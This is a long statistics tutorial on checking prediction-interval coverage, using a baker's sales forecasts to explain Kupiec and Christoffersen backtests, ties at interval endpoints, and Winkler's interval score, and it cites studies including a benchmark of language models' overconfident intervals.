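To find how the true coverage of the interval from the 2nd to the 18th smallest error varies, we can replace each of the 19 errors with the share of future errors below it, so an error at the median becomes 0.5. If the errors are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, these shares are 19 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and they divide that range into 20 gaps. The interval's true coverage is the total length of the 16 gaps between the 2nd and 18th smallest numbers. Any 16 gaps have the same distribution of total length, so the coverage has the same distribution as the total length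 of the first 16 gaps, which is the 16th smallest number. The chance that the true coverage is at most x is therefore the chance that at least 16 of 19 random numbers are at most x.

This is the Beta(16, 4) distribution, which has a mean of 16/20 = 0.80 and a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/21) ≈ 0.087. In 90% of batches the true coverage lies between about 64% and 92%, and in 13% of batches it is below 70%. With n calibration errors and an average coverage of c, the standard deviation is √(c(1 − c)/(n + 2)), so the noise from n calibration errors is almost the same size as the noise from n test errors.

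The baker's coverage rate varies by chance with both the calibration sample and the test sample. With 19 calibration errors and 20 test errors, the two sources happen to contribute equally to the variance, and the coverage rate has a standard deviation of 12.3 percentage points. If the baker drew new calibration and test samples each time, the interval would contain at least 18 of the 20 test errors about 31% of the time.

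A baker who wants to know whether the true coverage of Friday's interval, from −5 to +16, could be 80% should use the 21% from the binomial calculation. This 31% is about the method of taking the 2nd and 18th errors, so it is the figure for someone who wants to recommend that method to other bakers.

A huge test sample removes only the binomial noise. With 10,000 test errors, the baker might learn that this interval covers 86% of outcomes, but another bakery using the same method could get an interval that covers 72%. To judge a method, a researcher has to repeat the calibration as well, which is why Romano and colleagues averaged their comparison of interval methods over 20 random splits of each data set.

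### Kupiec's test of the number of misses

Banks have had to answer the same question about a forecast called value-at-risk, a loss that should be exceeded on only a stated share of days, typically 1% or 5%. It amounts to a prediction interval with one endpoint, and a larger loss is a miss. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, introduced a test that needs only the number of misses. Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, sets out the formula. It works for any interval:

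1. Count the x misses among n forecasts and calculate the observed miss rate, q = x/n.
2. Calculate how probable this record would be if the true miss rate were the target: α^x × (1 − α)^(n − x).
3. Do the same with q in place of α. No other miss rate makes the record more probable.
4. Divide the first result by the second, take the natural logarithm and multiply by −2.

The result is zero if the observed miss rate equals the target and grows as the gap between them widens. If the interval has the right coverage, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

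The baker has 2 misses in 20, so the observed miss rate q is 0.1, while the 80% claim sets α at 0.2. The two probabilities are 0.2² × 0.8¹⁸ = 0.00072 and 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸ = 0.00150, and the test statistic is 1.47. The test does not reject the 80% claim.

With only 20 errors, the test often passes intervals whose true coverage is too low. The statistic exceeds 3.84, the threshold for rejection, only if there are no misses or at least eight. An interval with a true coverage of 70% has a 23% chance of failing, and one with a true coverage of 60% has a 58% chance. Banks have the same problem over 250 trading days, about a year, when a 99% forecast passes with one to six misses. A forecast that misses on 2% of days, twice as often as it should, has only about a 24% chance of failing.

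### Christoffersen's tests of when the misses occur

Kupiec's test does not depend on the order of the misses. Twenty misses scattered over a few months and twenty in three consecutive weeks give the same result, although in the second case the intervals failed for three weeks. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, complained that most of the literature implicitly assumed that the spread of errors was constant, even where this was clearly false, and tested only the overall miss rate. He also required misses to be independent, so that a miss yesterday does not make a miss today more or less likely.

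The baker's test errors are sorted by size, so their order has no meaning. Suppose instead that the baker has kept records for 101 days in a row, which gives 100 pairs of consecutive days:

| | Hit today | Miss today |
|---|---|---|
| Hit yesterday | 70 | 10 |
| Miss yesterday | 10 | 10 |

Of the 100 "today" outcomes, 20 are misses, so the coverage rate is exactly 80% and Kupiec's statistic is zero. But the miss rate is 12.5% (10/80) after a hit and 50% (10/20) after a miss.

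Christoffersen's independence test compares two explanations of the record. In the first, every day has the same 20% chance of a miss. In the second, the chance is 12.5% after a hit and 50% after a miss. The logarithms of the two probabilities are

- one miss rate: 80 × ln 0.8 + 20 × ln 0.2 = −50.04
- two miss rates: 70 × ln 0.875 + 10 × ln 0.125 + 10 × ln 0.5 + 10 × ln 0.5 = −44.00

Twice the difference is 12.07, far above 3.84, so the test rejects independence. If misses were independent, a value this large would occur in about one in 2,000 records.

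His joint test checks both properties by comparing the model with two miss rates against a model in which both rates equal the target α. The statistic has two degrees of freedom, so the 5% limit is 5.99. It equals the sum of the other two statistics if we calculate all three from the same pairs of days. In the example it is 0 + 12.07, so the test rejects the interval, and the rejection is due to clustering.

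The independence test compares each day only with the day before. In an earlier example, the intervals contain the outcome on 90% of ordinary days but only 20% of Sundays. A miss on Sunday is usually followed by a hit on Monday, so the miss rate is about 15% after a miss and 21% after a hit. A year of such records would give a statistic of about 1.5, and the test would pass the method despite its Sunday failures. Pajhede notes that the tests also detect too few bad forecasts in simulations that resemble real financial returns. He extends them to cover the previous k days, suggesting 5, 10 or 20 trading days (a week, two weeks or a month).

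One of his versions estimates a separate miss rate for each number of days since the last miss. With a look-back of seven days, it suits the baker's Sunday misses well, because the chance of a miss today is about 70% if the last one was exactly a week ago. A baker who suspected Sundays could simply count the misses for each day of the week. Pajhede also simulates the test's distribution and advises against relying on the chi-squared limits, because a test that uses them can reject good forecasts at the wrong rate in samples of realistic size.

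Clustering matters even for the overall coverage rate, because it makes the binomial standard error too small. In the baker's record of 100 pairs, the chance of a miss is 37.5 percentage points higher the day after a miss than the day after a hit. For a long record with this pattern, the variance of the coverage rate is 2.2 times the binomial value, so 100 days carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. The standard error rises from 4.0 points to 5.9.

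Cases can also be dependent because they belong to the same group. *A Physics-Informed Hybrid Forward-Inverse Machine Learning Framework for High-Dimensional Sparse Recipe Reconstruction* (2026) tested 80% intervals for a colour-matching problem on 212 cases from 85 groups of recipes. One method's coverage rate was 74.1%. If the 212 cases were independent, Kupiec's statistic would be about 4.4 and we would reject the 80% target. The study instead resampled whole recipe groups 2,000 times, and the resulting confidence interval for the coverage rate included 80%. To handle the same problem with hurricanes, *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) keeps all cases from one storm on the same side of the split between calibration and test data.

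### Which side the misses fall on

The symmetric interval, with a margin of 9 loaves on each side, contains 16 of the 20 test errors. Its coverage rate is 80%, and Kupiec's statistic is zero. But all four errors outside the interval (11, 14, 16 and 19) lie above it.

| Errors at the endpoints | Coverage rate | Lower misses | Upper misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 and +9 | 80% | 0 | 4 |
| −6 and +12 | 80% | 1 | 3 |
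| −5 and +16 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| −4 and +24 | 90% | 2 | 0 |

With only four misses, all would fall on the same side one time in eight if each were equally likely to fall on either side. The calibration sample adds evidence, because its three errors outside the symmetric interval (12, 16 and 24) are also positive. Their signs are still informative because the baker used only the errors' absolute sizes to set the margin. If errors were symmetric, all seven would have the same sign only one time in 64.

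A forecaster can also apply Kupiec's test to each side separately, with that side's intended miss share as the target. For the symmetric interval, with a target of 10% per side, the statistic is 1.8 for the upper side and 4.2 for the lower side. The lower side's value exceeds 3.84, so the test rejects the interval for having too few lower misses. But an interval with a true lower miss share of 10% would have no lower misses in 20 cases 12% of the time, so the test's false alarm rate is well above the nominal 5%. Pajhede describes this kind of small-sample distortion.

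Another way to check direction is to count the share of outcomes below each endpoint, which should be 10% and 90% for an equal-tailed 80% interval. *t0* (2026), which introduces a general-purpose time-series forecasting model, measures both this and the coverage of the whole band. Over 97 forecasting tasks, the model's 80% band covered 78.4% of outcomes and its 50% band covered 47.8%. These shortfalls are small, but the coverage of a whole band doesn't show whether they come from one side or both.

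### Average coverage and coverage within groups

The overall rate can also be close to its target when some groups have too much coverage and others too little. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared TimesFM-3, a forecasting model from Google, with classical methods on data simulated from nine different processes. Coverage of TimesFM-3's 80% intervals averaged between 80.2% and 83.4% at every series length tested. For individual combinations of process and length, coverage ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%.

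The study therefore also averaged the absolute gap between each scenario's coverage and the target, so that gaps above and below the target could not cancel. TimesFM-3 had the smallest average gap at 4.7 points, followed by an automatic version of ARIMA, a standard family of time-series models, at 6.6. A method that repeats last season's value had an average gap of 14.4 points.

In one process, the series jumped to a new level, which inflated the classical methods' estimates of the error spread. Their 80% intervals therefore covered between 96.6% and 99.9% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's covered between 82.8% and 88.9% and were about half as wide. If coverage had been averaged over all nine processes, the classical methods' excess coverage in this one would have offset shortfalls in the others.

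Fertility forecasts show a similar spread in real data. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), the intervals of three models contain close to the stated share of observations, averaged over populations. But one model's 95% intervals contain every observation in 57% of populations and fewer than 80% of observations in 6%. For countries that started with moderately low fertility, the 80% intervals of another model, BayesTFR, contain about 63% of observations in the last five years of the forecast.

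Coverage will vary somewhat between groups by chance, even if every group's intervals are correctly calibrated. Suppose each population had 11 independent observations. Perfect 95% intervals would then contain all 11 in 57% of populations, the same as the study found. They would contain fewer than 80% in only about 1.5% of populations, so the study's 6% is probably not all due to chance. But fertility is similar from one year to the next, so misses may come in runs, which could account for some of the excess.

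Coverage also depends on how we group the cases. The hurricane study built 90% intervals that covered 91.7% of wind changes and 91.6% of pressure changes. On storms that went through rapid intensification, every interval method covered less than 90%. This is worrying because those storms are the most dangerous, but they were grouped by how quickly they strengthened, and a group chosen by outcome tends to include more misses. If the baker looked only at days when sales were more than 16 loaves above the forecast, coverage would be 0%, however good the intervals were. To see whether the intervals are too narrow for dangerous storms, we would need to group storms by what forecasters knew beforehand, such as sea temperature or the predicted chance of rapid strengthening.

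Coverage can also drop sharply outside the range of the calibration data. Cham, Tama and Wang (2026), in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, used a language model to propose equations that fit scientific data, then set the interval margins from held-out errors. The intervals reached their target coverage on new cases inside the original range of inputs but frequently fell short outside it. Equations that fit the same data almost equally well can give very different predictions beyond its range. Cham and colleagues improved coverage there by widening the intervals where the candidate equations' predictions differed.

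### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every case

A baker might want 80% coverage for every possible day, which is a stronger requirement than 80% on average or on Sundays. Suppose the forecast depends on the temperature, measured so finely that no two days have the same value. The baker then wants 80% coverage on days of exactly 21.37 degrees, and at every other temperature, without assuming anything about how sales behave.

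Because the past data contain no day of exactly 21.37 degrees, the baker can't rule out that sales jump to 5,000 loaves in a tiny range around that temperature and are normal everywhere else. A coverage guarantee without assumptions has to hold in that case too. If the range is small enough, the baker's data will almost certainly be the same with or without the jump, and the method will produce the same interval. To have 80% coverage in both cases, the interval at 21.37 degrees would have to contain 5,000 in about 80% of samples. The same argument works for 50,000 or any other number, so the interval would usually have to be infinitely wide.

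Cuonzo and Deliu cite proofs of this impossibility by Lei and Wasserman in 2014 and by Barber and colleagues in 2021. One trivial way around it is for the baker to ignore the data and, at random, forecast "any number at all" on 80% of days and an empty range on the other 20%. These forecasts are useless, but they have exactly 80% coverage at every temperature, and their misses are independent, so they would normally pass the tests of Kupiec and Christoffersen.

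In practice, the baker can divide days into a few groups, each large enough to have its own margins, or assume that errors at 21 degrees resemble those at 22. The first option guarantees coverage only on average within each group, and the second depends on how well the assumption holds. A test sample can't confirm coverage for a single case either, because each case has only one outcome. Wibbeke and colleagues note that methods for measuring this point-wise coverage require knowing the process that generated the data, which limits them to simulations.

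### Language models' 90% intervals

Some failures are too large for these subtleties to matter. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 language models for 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. A program generated the questions from news articles, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after every model's documented knowledge cutoff. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025.

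None reached 90%. These are eight of the 11:

| Model | Coverage rate | Misses per 1,000 (target: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 209 |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 236 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 247 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 254 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 264 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 320 |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 373 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 385 |

The models stated their intervals directly, so there is no calibration sample and only the test sample adds noise. For a perfect 90% forecaster, the standard error on 1,000 questions is 0.95 points. The best model is 10.9 points short of 90%, which is more than 11 standard errors, and Kupiec's statistic is about 104. Questions about the same news event may be related, but even if the 1,000 were only as informative as 100 independent ones, the gap would be 3.6 standard errors. Picking the best of 11 models can't explain the gap either, because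 that choice tends to favour a lucky model, which would make the gap look smaller. Noise does matter for the order of the models, because those from Grok 4 to Claude Opus 4.6 are within three points of each other and each rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

The overall rate is an average over easy and hard questions. One of the easy ones asked for the confirmed death toll of a June 2025 air crash, a figure that news reports had largely settled by August. Across all models, coverage was about 86% on questions where the model searched once and 65% where it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because models searched more on harder questions, not because searching made the intervals worse.

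Coverage also fell as the answers got larger. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several covered fewer than half. Like the rapidly strengthening storms, these questions are grouped by the actual value, so the groups with large values contain a disproportionate number of answers that turned out higher than expected. This probably explains only a small part of the drop, because the groups differ by factors of ten and a forecaster can usually tell in advance whether an answer will be nearer to 5 or to 500,000. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since even with only 50 questions in a group, the measured coverage of a 90% forecaster would have a standard error of about 4 points.

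The models adjusted their intervals, but not enough. They generally gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off. In a separate test with targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, three models widened their intervals for the higher targets, but the gap between target and coverage grew. Mentioning the 90% target raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 68.2% to 75.3%. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6% but made little difference to GPT-5.1's.

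An earlier test found an even larger shortfall. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several models for 99% intervals around their answers to estimation questions, and these intervals contained the true answer 65% of the time on average. The questions involved rough calculations rather than future events, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the intervals were far too narrow in both tests.

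Newer models may do better, since Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer generations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had better coverage than their predecessors. FutureSearch (2026), which builds forecasting systems, tested later models on 371 numerical questions between June and August 2026. It scored their whole probability distributions, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same, at 0.128 and 0.130, where lower is better. Such a score depends on both the accuracy of a forecast and how well its stated uncertainty matches its errors, so we can't use it to work out how often a 90% interval from either model would contain the answer. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published coverage rate for these models on questions like those in QuantSightBench.

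## Observations on or near an endpoint

The baker's 90% coverage rate depends on two errors that fall exactly on the interval's endpoints. Of the 20 test errors, 16 lie strictly between −5 and +16, two (−7 and +19) lie outside, one is exactly −5, and one is exactly +16. There are three common ways to count the two errors on the endpoints.

| Counting rule | Errors inside | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|
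| An endpoint belongs to the interval (closed) | 18 | 90% |
| A value on an endpoint counts as half inside (half credit) | 17 | 85% |
| An endpoint does not belong to the interval (open) | 16 | 80% |

Against the 80% target, the interval looks too wide under the first rule and exactly right under the third. If a reviewer had required coverage of at least 90%, the counting rule alone would have determined whether the baker passed.

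The 10-point difference between the open and closed rules is about as large as the binomial noise in 20 errors, but unlike the noise, it does not tend to shrink as the sample grows. On average, it equals the chance that an error lands exactly on an endpoint. The densities at the baker's two endpoints are about 5% and 1.25% per loaf, so about 6% of errors should land on one or the other, and the rules would still differ by about 6 points with 20,000 test errors. If the baker measured sales in units a tenth as large, the rules would differ by only about 0.6 points.

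### Why intervals usually include their endpoints

Most authors use closed intervals. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, give three reasons to do so. First, an interval for a discrete quantity may shrink to a single value, which an open interval cannot represent. Second, a closed interval fits the view of the median as a central interval with 0% coverage. Third, earlier work on scoring intervals used closed ones. They do not think a more general treatment would bring enough benefit to justify the extra complexity.

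When many observations share the same value, an interval's coverage can depend heavily on whether it includes its endpoints. Ullah (2026), in *Multiscale Sequential Auditing of Quantile Regression with Point Masses*, used survey data on how often people had seen a doctor in the previous two weeks. In the half of the data held out for testing, 80.2% of the 2,595 people had not gone at all. "From 0 to 0 visits" is therefore an excellent 80% interval if it is closed, but if it is open it contains nothing and has zero coverage.

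For whole numbers, the open interval from 95 to 116 contains the same values as the closed interval from 96 to 115. A baker who announces "95 to 116 loaves" and counts the endpoints as misses is therefore judging the narrower closed interval. The baker should judge the interval announced, and few people who heard it would call sales of 116 a miss.

### Where ties come from

Ullah lists counts, rounded measurements and structural zeros, which are outcomes that must be zero, such as sales on a day when the shop is closed. A limit on the outcome has a similar effect. Suppose the baker makes 110 loaves a day and sells out on 30% of days, so that sales on those days are exactly 110. An interval that ends at 110 has an upper miss rate of 0% under the closed rule and 30% under the open rule, and neither rate measures how many loaves customers wanted.

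Rounding can create ties between values that differ. Two temperatures recorded as 16 degrees were probably different before rounding, perhaps 15.8 and 16.3. If one is the calibration value that sets the endpoint and the other is a test value, each is equally likely to be the larger, so half credit is a sensible rule. This reasoning doesn't apply to two days with sales of 116 loaves, because those values are exactly equal.

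### When no interval has exactly 80% coverage

A forecaster wants an interval with at least 80% coverage for the roll of a fair die. An interval of four faces, such as 2 to 5, has a coverage of 4/6, or 67%, and one of five faces has a coverage of 5/6, or 83%. No interval has a coverage between these two values, so the forecaster must use five faces. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) notes that exact coverage may be impossible for a discrete outcome, whatever the method.

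The problem gets worse if the interval must also be equal-tailed, with at most 10% of outcomes falling outside it on each side. Leaving out the 1 puts 16.7% of outcomes below the interval, and leaving out the 6 puts as many above it. The interval must therefore run from 1 to 6, which gives 100% coverage.

A test of exact coverage will eventually reject such forecasts, even though nothing is wrong with them. For the interval from 1 to 5, Kupiec's test would reject the 80% claim about half the time after roughly 530 die rolls, and nearly always after several thousand. Ullah simulated 2,000 series in which the forecast was the correct median but half of the outcomes equaled it. A test for exactly 50% of outcomes at or below the median rejected the forecast in every series within 1,000 observations.

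Brehmer and Gneiting discuss an obvious repair, which is to test only whether coverage is at least 80%. They reject it because such a test can never detect an interval that is too wide. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, use a condition with two limits on each side. For an equal-tailed 80% interval, at most 10% of outcomes should lie strictly below the lower endpoint, and at least 10% should lie at or below it. The same applies above the upper endpoint. It follows that

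open coverage ≤ 80% ≤ closed coverage.

The baker's interval meets this condition in the test sample. Of the 20 errors, one (5%) is below −5 and two (10%) are at or below it, and the figures for the upper endpoint are the same. The interval with a width multiplier of 1.5, from −7.5 to +24, contains every test error by either rule, so it fails the condition.

The condition becomes weaker as ties become more common. In the doctor data, 80.2% of people have zero visits and no one has fewer, so zero would pass as the 10% quantile, the median or the 75% quantile. In *Coverage probability of prediction intervals for discrete random variables*, Wang (2008) calculates the exact minimum and average coverage of a discrete interval. A forecaster could then compare the coverage rate with a figure the method can reach.

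### Half credit and other ways to split a tie

Half credit gives the average result of deciding each tie by coin toss. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) uses it to check monthly forecasts for 27 countries, with 100 one-month-ahead forecasts for each. Averaged over countries, 10.0% of outcomes counted as below the 10% quantile and 90.4% as below the 90% quantile. In Hungary, though, 11% counted as below the 1% quantile. The study attributes Hungary's unusual figures to political decisions there, but half credit could also produce this result. If the correct forecast for each month gave a 22% chance of no applications, the 1% quantile would be zero, and half credit would count 11% of outcomes as below it on average.

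The doctor data show the same problem at a higher quantile. Ullah's forecasts of the 90% quantile were above the actual number of visits for 64.4% of people, equal to it for 31.1% and below it for 4.5%. Closed counting gives 95.5% coverage, which makes the forecasts look too high, while half credit gives 80%, which makes them look too low. Ullah's own test, which uses two limits like those of Allen and colleagues, gave no evidence against the forecasts.

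The credit that makes the average coverage exact depends on the case. For the baker, we can find it by breaking ties between errors at random, since the usual counting argument then gives exactly 80% coverage. An error of −5 ties with one calibration error, the one that sets the lower endpoint, and ranks above it in half of the random draws, so half credit is right. If the calibration sample had begun −6, −5, −5, −5, a new error of −5 would rank above the second-smallest calibration error in three draws out of four, so the right credit would be 3/4.

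Paige, Fuglstad and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Multiresolution Modeling of Georeferenced Data*, calculate the credit from the forecast distribution instead. For the die and the interval from 1 to 6, 10% of rolls should count as misses on the lower side. A roll of 1 has a probability of 16.7%, so 60% of those rolls should count as misses, which makes the credit 0.4. A roll of 6 gets the same credit, so the coverage is 4/6 + 0.4 × 2/6, or exactly 80%. Their printed formula sets the credit for endpoint values to the chance of a miss, here 0.6, which seems to be a slip because it would give a coverage of 87%. The method needs a full forecast distribution, which the baker does not have.

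*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) describes a randomised version of the same idea for checking whole distributions. A die roll of 1 takes up the first sixth of the forecast distribution, so the forecaster replaces it with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/6, which is below 0.1 in 60% of cases.

Some researchers randomise whether the interval includes its endpoints. The data in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) include the ages of abalone, a kind of shellfish, in whole years. The interval is closed with probability p and open otherwise, and the training data determine p. If the baker did this with the 19 calibration errors, of which 17 are inside by the closed rule and 15 by the open rule, p would be 0.1. An interval whose endpoints count one time in ten wouldn't suit someone planning Friday's baking, but the method is useful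 in research. According to *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023), one method's intervals can be wider than another's only because of ties or because its ranks were rounded up. Randomising removes both effects from the comparison.

### One past error sets each endpoint

An endpoint's position is also partly due to chance, because it depends on a single day's sales. Under any rule, the test error of 16 would have been a miss if the 18th smallest calibration error had been 15 instead of 16, and a hit if it had been 17.

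Moving one rank inward or outward changes the margin much more:

| Upper endpoint set by | Upper margin | Average true coverage | Test errors inside (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th error | 12 | 75% | 16 (80%) |
| 18th error | 16 | 80% | 18 (90%) |
| 19th error | 24 | 85% | 19 (95%) |

Wide gaps like these are normal in a long tail. If large errors tail off exponentially with a mean of 9 loaves, the expected gap is 9 loaves between the largest and second-largest errors, and 4.5 between the second and third. With 199 calibration errors, the gaps around the upper endpoint would be about half a loaf.

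Losing a single record can matter even more. With 18 errors, the rounding rule of Barber and colleagues selects the lowest and the highest. If the baker lost the record of any of the 17 days between the two extremes, the interval would run from −6 to +24 and its width would increase from 21 loaves to 30.

A forecaster can make the jumps smaller by choosing an endpoint between two ranked errors, such as 14 for the upper margin. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (2026) notes that the coverage of such a threshold always lies between the coverages of its two neighbours. The baker's interval is less erratic, but the baker now knows only that its average coverage is between 75% and 80%.

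### When the method creates the ties

Ties among calibration errors can also make an interval far too wide. They did so in Cuonzo and Deliu's simulation, for the method that could move an estimated quantile outward but never inward. This method measures how far past values lay above the estimate and counts any value below it as zero, so all the values below it are tied.

The failure occurs with the baker's data if the first estimate of the upper margin is too high, say 20. Only one calibration error, 24, is above 20, so the distances are 18 zeros and a 4. The 18th smallest is zero, so the correction is zero and the margin stays at 20. If the baker keeps the signs, the distances are the errors minus 20, the 18th smallest is −4, and the margin falls to 16.

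In the simulation with a long lower tail, the first estimate came from a normal distribution and was so high that almost every past value was below it. Cuonzo and Deliu report the results for a target of 95% coverage on the upper side:

| Distances above the estimate | Upper coverage | Overall coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative values set to zero | 100% | 95.4% | 3.356 |
| Sign kept | 96.9% | 92.3% | 2.740 |

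Keeping the sign made the intervals 18% narrower. With normal data, where the first estimate was about right, the widths were almost the same, at 3.428 and 3.405. The usual limit of 1/(n + 1) on excess coverage holds only without ties, so it does not rule out this failure. The simulated values were continuous, so the ties in the simulation came from setting negative distances to zero, whereas the baker's ties came from the data.

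### Near misses and far misses

Coverage counts a miss by 0.1 the same as a miss by 50. *Forecasting With Factor-Augmented Quantile Autoregressions* (2020) mentions this limitation when it uses coverage to judge quantile forecasts. In the baker's test sample, −7 misses the interval by 2 loaves and +19 misses it by 3.

Both of the baker's misses are small compared with the interval's width of 21 loaves, which is mildly reassuring. But one upper miss is little evidence about how large future ones will be. With the same exponential tail as before, upper misses fall an average of 9 loaves beyond the endpoint, wherever the endpoint is.

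A careful report therefore needs the counting rule, coverage by both the open and closed rules, the number of misses on each side and their distances. For a small sample, five counts supply nearly all of this:

| Position of the error | Number | Distance beyond the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Below −5 | 1 | 2 loaves |
| Exactly −5 | 1 | 0 |
| Between −5 and +16 | 16 | |
| Exactly +16 | 1 | 0 |
| Above +16 | 1 | 3 loaves |

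Readers can calculate the 80%, 85% and 90% from these counts. For a larger sample, the median and the largest distance on each side can replace the individual distances. The baker should choose the counting rule before looking at the test errors, or she may be tempted to pick the one that gives the better figure.

### Is a tolerance band just a wider interval?

Counting values within a small distance of an endpoint as inside the interval gives the coverage of a wider interval. With a tolerance of 2 loaves, the error of −7 becomes a hit and the baker's coverage rises to 95%, but this is the coverage of the interval from −7 to +18, which is 25 loaves wide instead of 21. A forecaster who reports this coverage with the narrower width makes the method look better than it is.

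There are two possible arguments for a tolerance band. The first is that small misses may be harmless, for example if the baker can borrow two loaves from the shop next door. A penalty that grows with the size of the miss accounts for this better. The second is that measurements are imprecise, so a recorded near miss may really have been a hit. But a recorded near hit may equally have been a miss, and a tolerance band corrects only the first kind of error.

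Moving both endpoints inward as well as outward avoids this bias and shows how much the coverage rate depends on values near them:

| Both endpoints moved by | Errors at the endpoints | Width | Coverage rate (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 loaves inward | −3 and +14 | 17 | 70% |
| 1 loaf inward | −4 and +15 | 19 | 80% |
| 0 | −5 and +16 | 21 | 90% |
| 1 loaf outward | −6 and +17 | 23 | 90% |
| 2 loaves outward | −7 and +18 | 25 | 95% |

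As with the width multiplier, moving inward changes the coverage rate more than moving outward.

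## Scoring width and misses together

Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster who knows nothing can reach 80% by giving an interval that contains every possible value on a random 80% of days and one that is sure to miss on the rest.

Scoring by average width alone has the opposite problem, because the best score goes to an interval with the point forecast as both endpoints. That interval has zero width, and on the baker's test sample it contains one error in 20.

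Reporting both width and coverage helps, but the baker still can't tell from them whether intervals 21 loaves wide with 90% coverage are better than intervals 18 loaves wide with 80%. Neither number depends on how far the misses fall outside the interval.

### The interval score

Robert Winkler proposed a way to combine all three in 1972. For an interval from l to u with target coverage 1 − α,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance of the actual value outside the interval.

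For an 80% interval, each loaf of width adds 1 to the score, and each loaf by which sales fall outside the interval adds 10. A lower score is better. The baker's interval from −5 to +16 scores 21 on a day without a miss. On a day with an error of +19, it scores 21 + 30 = 51. The table gives average scores over the 20 test errors.

| Errors at the endpoints | Coverage rate | Width | Total distance of misses | Average penalty | Interval score |
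|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 and +9 | 80% | 18 | 24 | 12 | 30 |
| −6 and +12 | 80% | 18 | 14 | 7 | 25 |
| −5 and +16 | 90% | 21 | 5 | 2.5 | 23.5 |
| −4 and +24 | 90% | 28 | 4 | 2 | 30 |

The symmetric interval and the one from −6 to +12 both have exactly 80% coverage and the same width, but the symmetric interval misses by much more. The equal-tailed interval scores better than either because it is 3 loaves wider but reduces the penalties by at least 4.5. The zero-width interval scores 57 and the infinite one scores infinity.

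A value exactly on an endpoint is at distance zero, so the score is the same whether the baker counts it as a hit or a miss.

Twenty errors are too few to rank the intervals reliably. The equal-tailed interval beats the symmetric one by 6.5 points, but a few large errors account for nearly all of that difference, so its standard error is about 5.5. The equal-tailed interval beats the interval from −6 to +12 by 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.9.

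### Why honest quantiles give the best score

The interval score penalizes width and misses in the same way as the costs of the part-baked loaves did. With a penalty of 1 per loaf of width and 10 per loaf by which the outcome falls outside the interval, the best miss share on each side is 1/10. The best expected score therefore comes from the true 10% and 90% quantiles, which are the ends of an equal-tailed 80% interval. Statisticians call a score "consistent" if the correct answer always has the best expected score. A closely related term for forecasts in general is "proper".

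The same result follows from splitting the score in two. The quantile loss for a share τ charges τ for each unit by which the actual value exceeds the estimate and 1 − τ for each unit by which it falls short. Its expected value is lowest at the true quantile. The interval score is a sum of two such losses:

score = (2/α) × (loss of l as the α/2 quantile + loss of u as the 1 − α/2 quantile).

For the error of +19, the lower endpoint of −5 has a loss of 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 and the upper endpoint of +16 has a loss of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Ten times their sum is 51, as before.

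The split also shows which endpoint adds more to the score. Of the equal-tailed interval's 23.5 points, 8.7 come from the lower endpoint and 14.8 from the upper. The symmetric interval scores worse at both endpoints, with 11.7 points from the lower and 18.3 from the upper.

On the test sample, the lowest possible score is 23.5, which any lower endpoint between −5 and −4 gives when paired with any upper endpoint between +14 and +16. The baker's margins come from different errors, so it is partly luck that they reach this minimum.

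Brehmer and Gneiting give an example of the same flatness. A count equals 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. For an 80% target, the intervals from 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 are all valid equal-tailed intervals, with coverage between 80% and 100%, and each has an expected score of 3. Widening the interval from 1–2 to 0–3 adds 2 to the width and reduces the expected penalty by 2. The score therefore gives a forecaster no reason to prefer the narrowest valid interval. It still compares forecasts of counts fairly, whereas tests of exact coverage eventually reject even correct forecasts.

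Other scores are also consistent for equal-tailed intervals, but Brehmer and Gneiting prove that Winkler's is essentially the only one that treats lower and upper misses alike and stays the same when the interval and the outcome shift by the same amount.

### Scores for unequal miss shares

If the baker wants unequal miss shares, the penalties have to differ too:

score = (u − l) + (1/α−) × distance below l + (1/α+) × distance above u.

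If an interval is meant to leave 5% of outcomes below it and 15% above, each loaf below the interval adds 20 to the score and each loaf above it adds 6.7. Brehmer and Gneiting note that no consistent score for unequal shares can treat lower and upper misses alike.

| Errors at the endpoints | 10% below, 10% above | 5% below, 15% above | 15% below, 5% above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 and +9 | 30 | 26 | 42 |
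| −6 and +12 | 25 | 23.3 | 31.3 |
| −5 and +16 | 23.5 | 24 | 24.7 |
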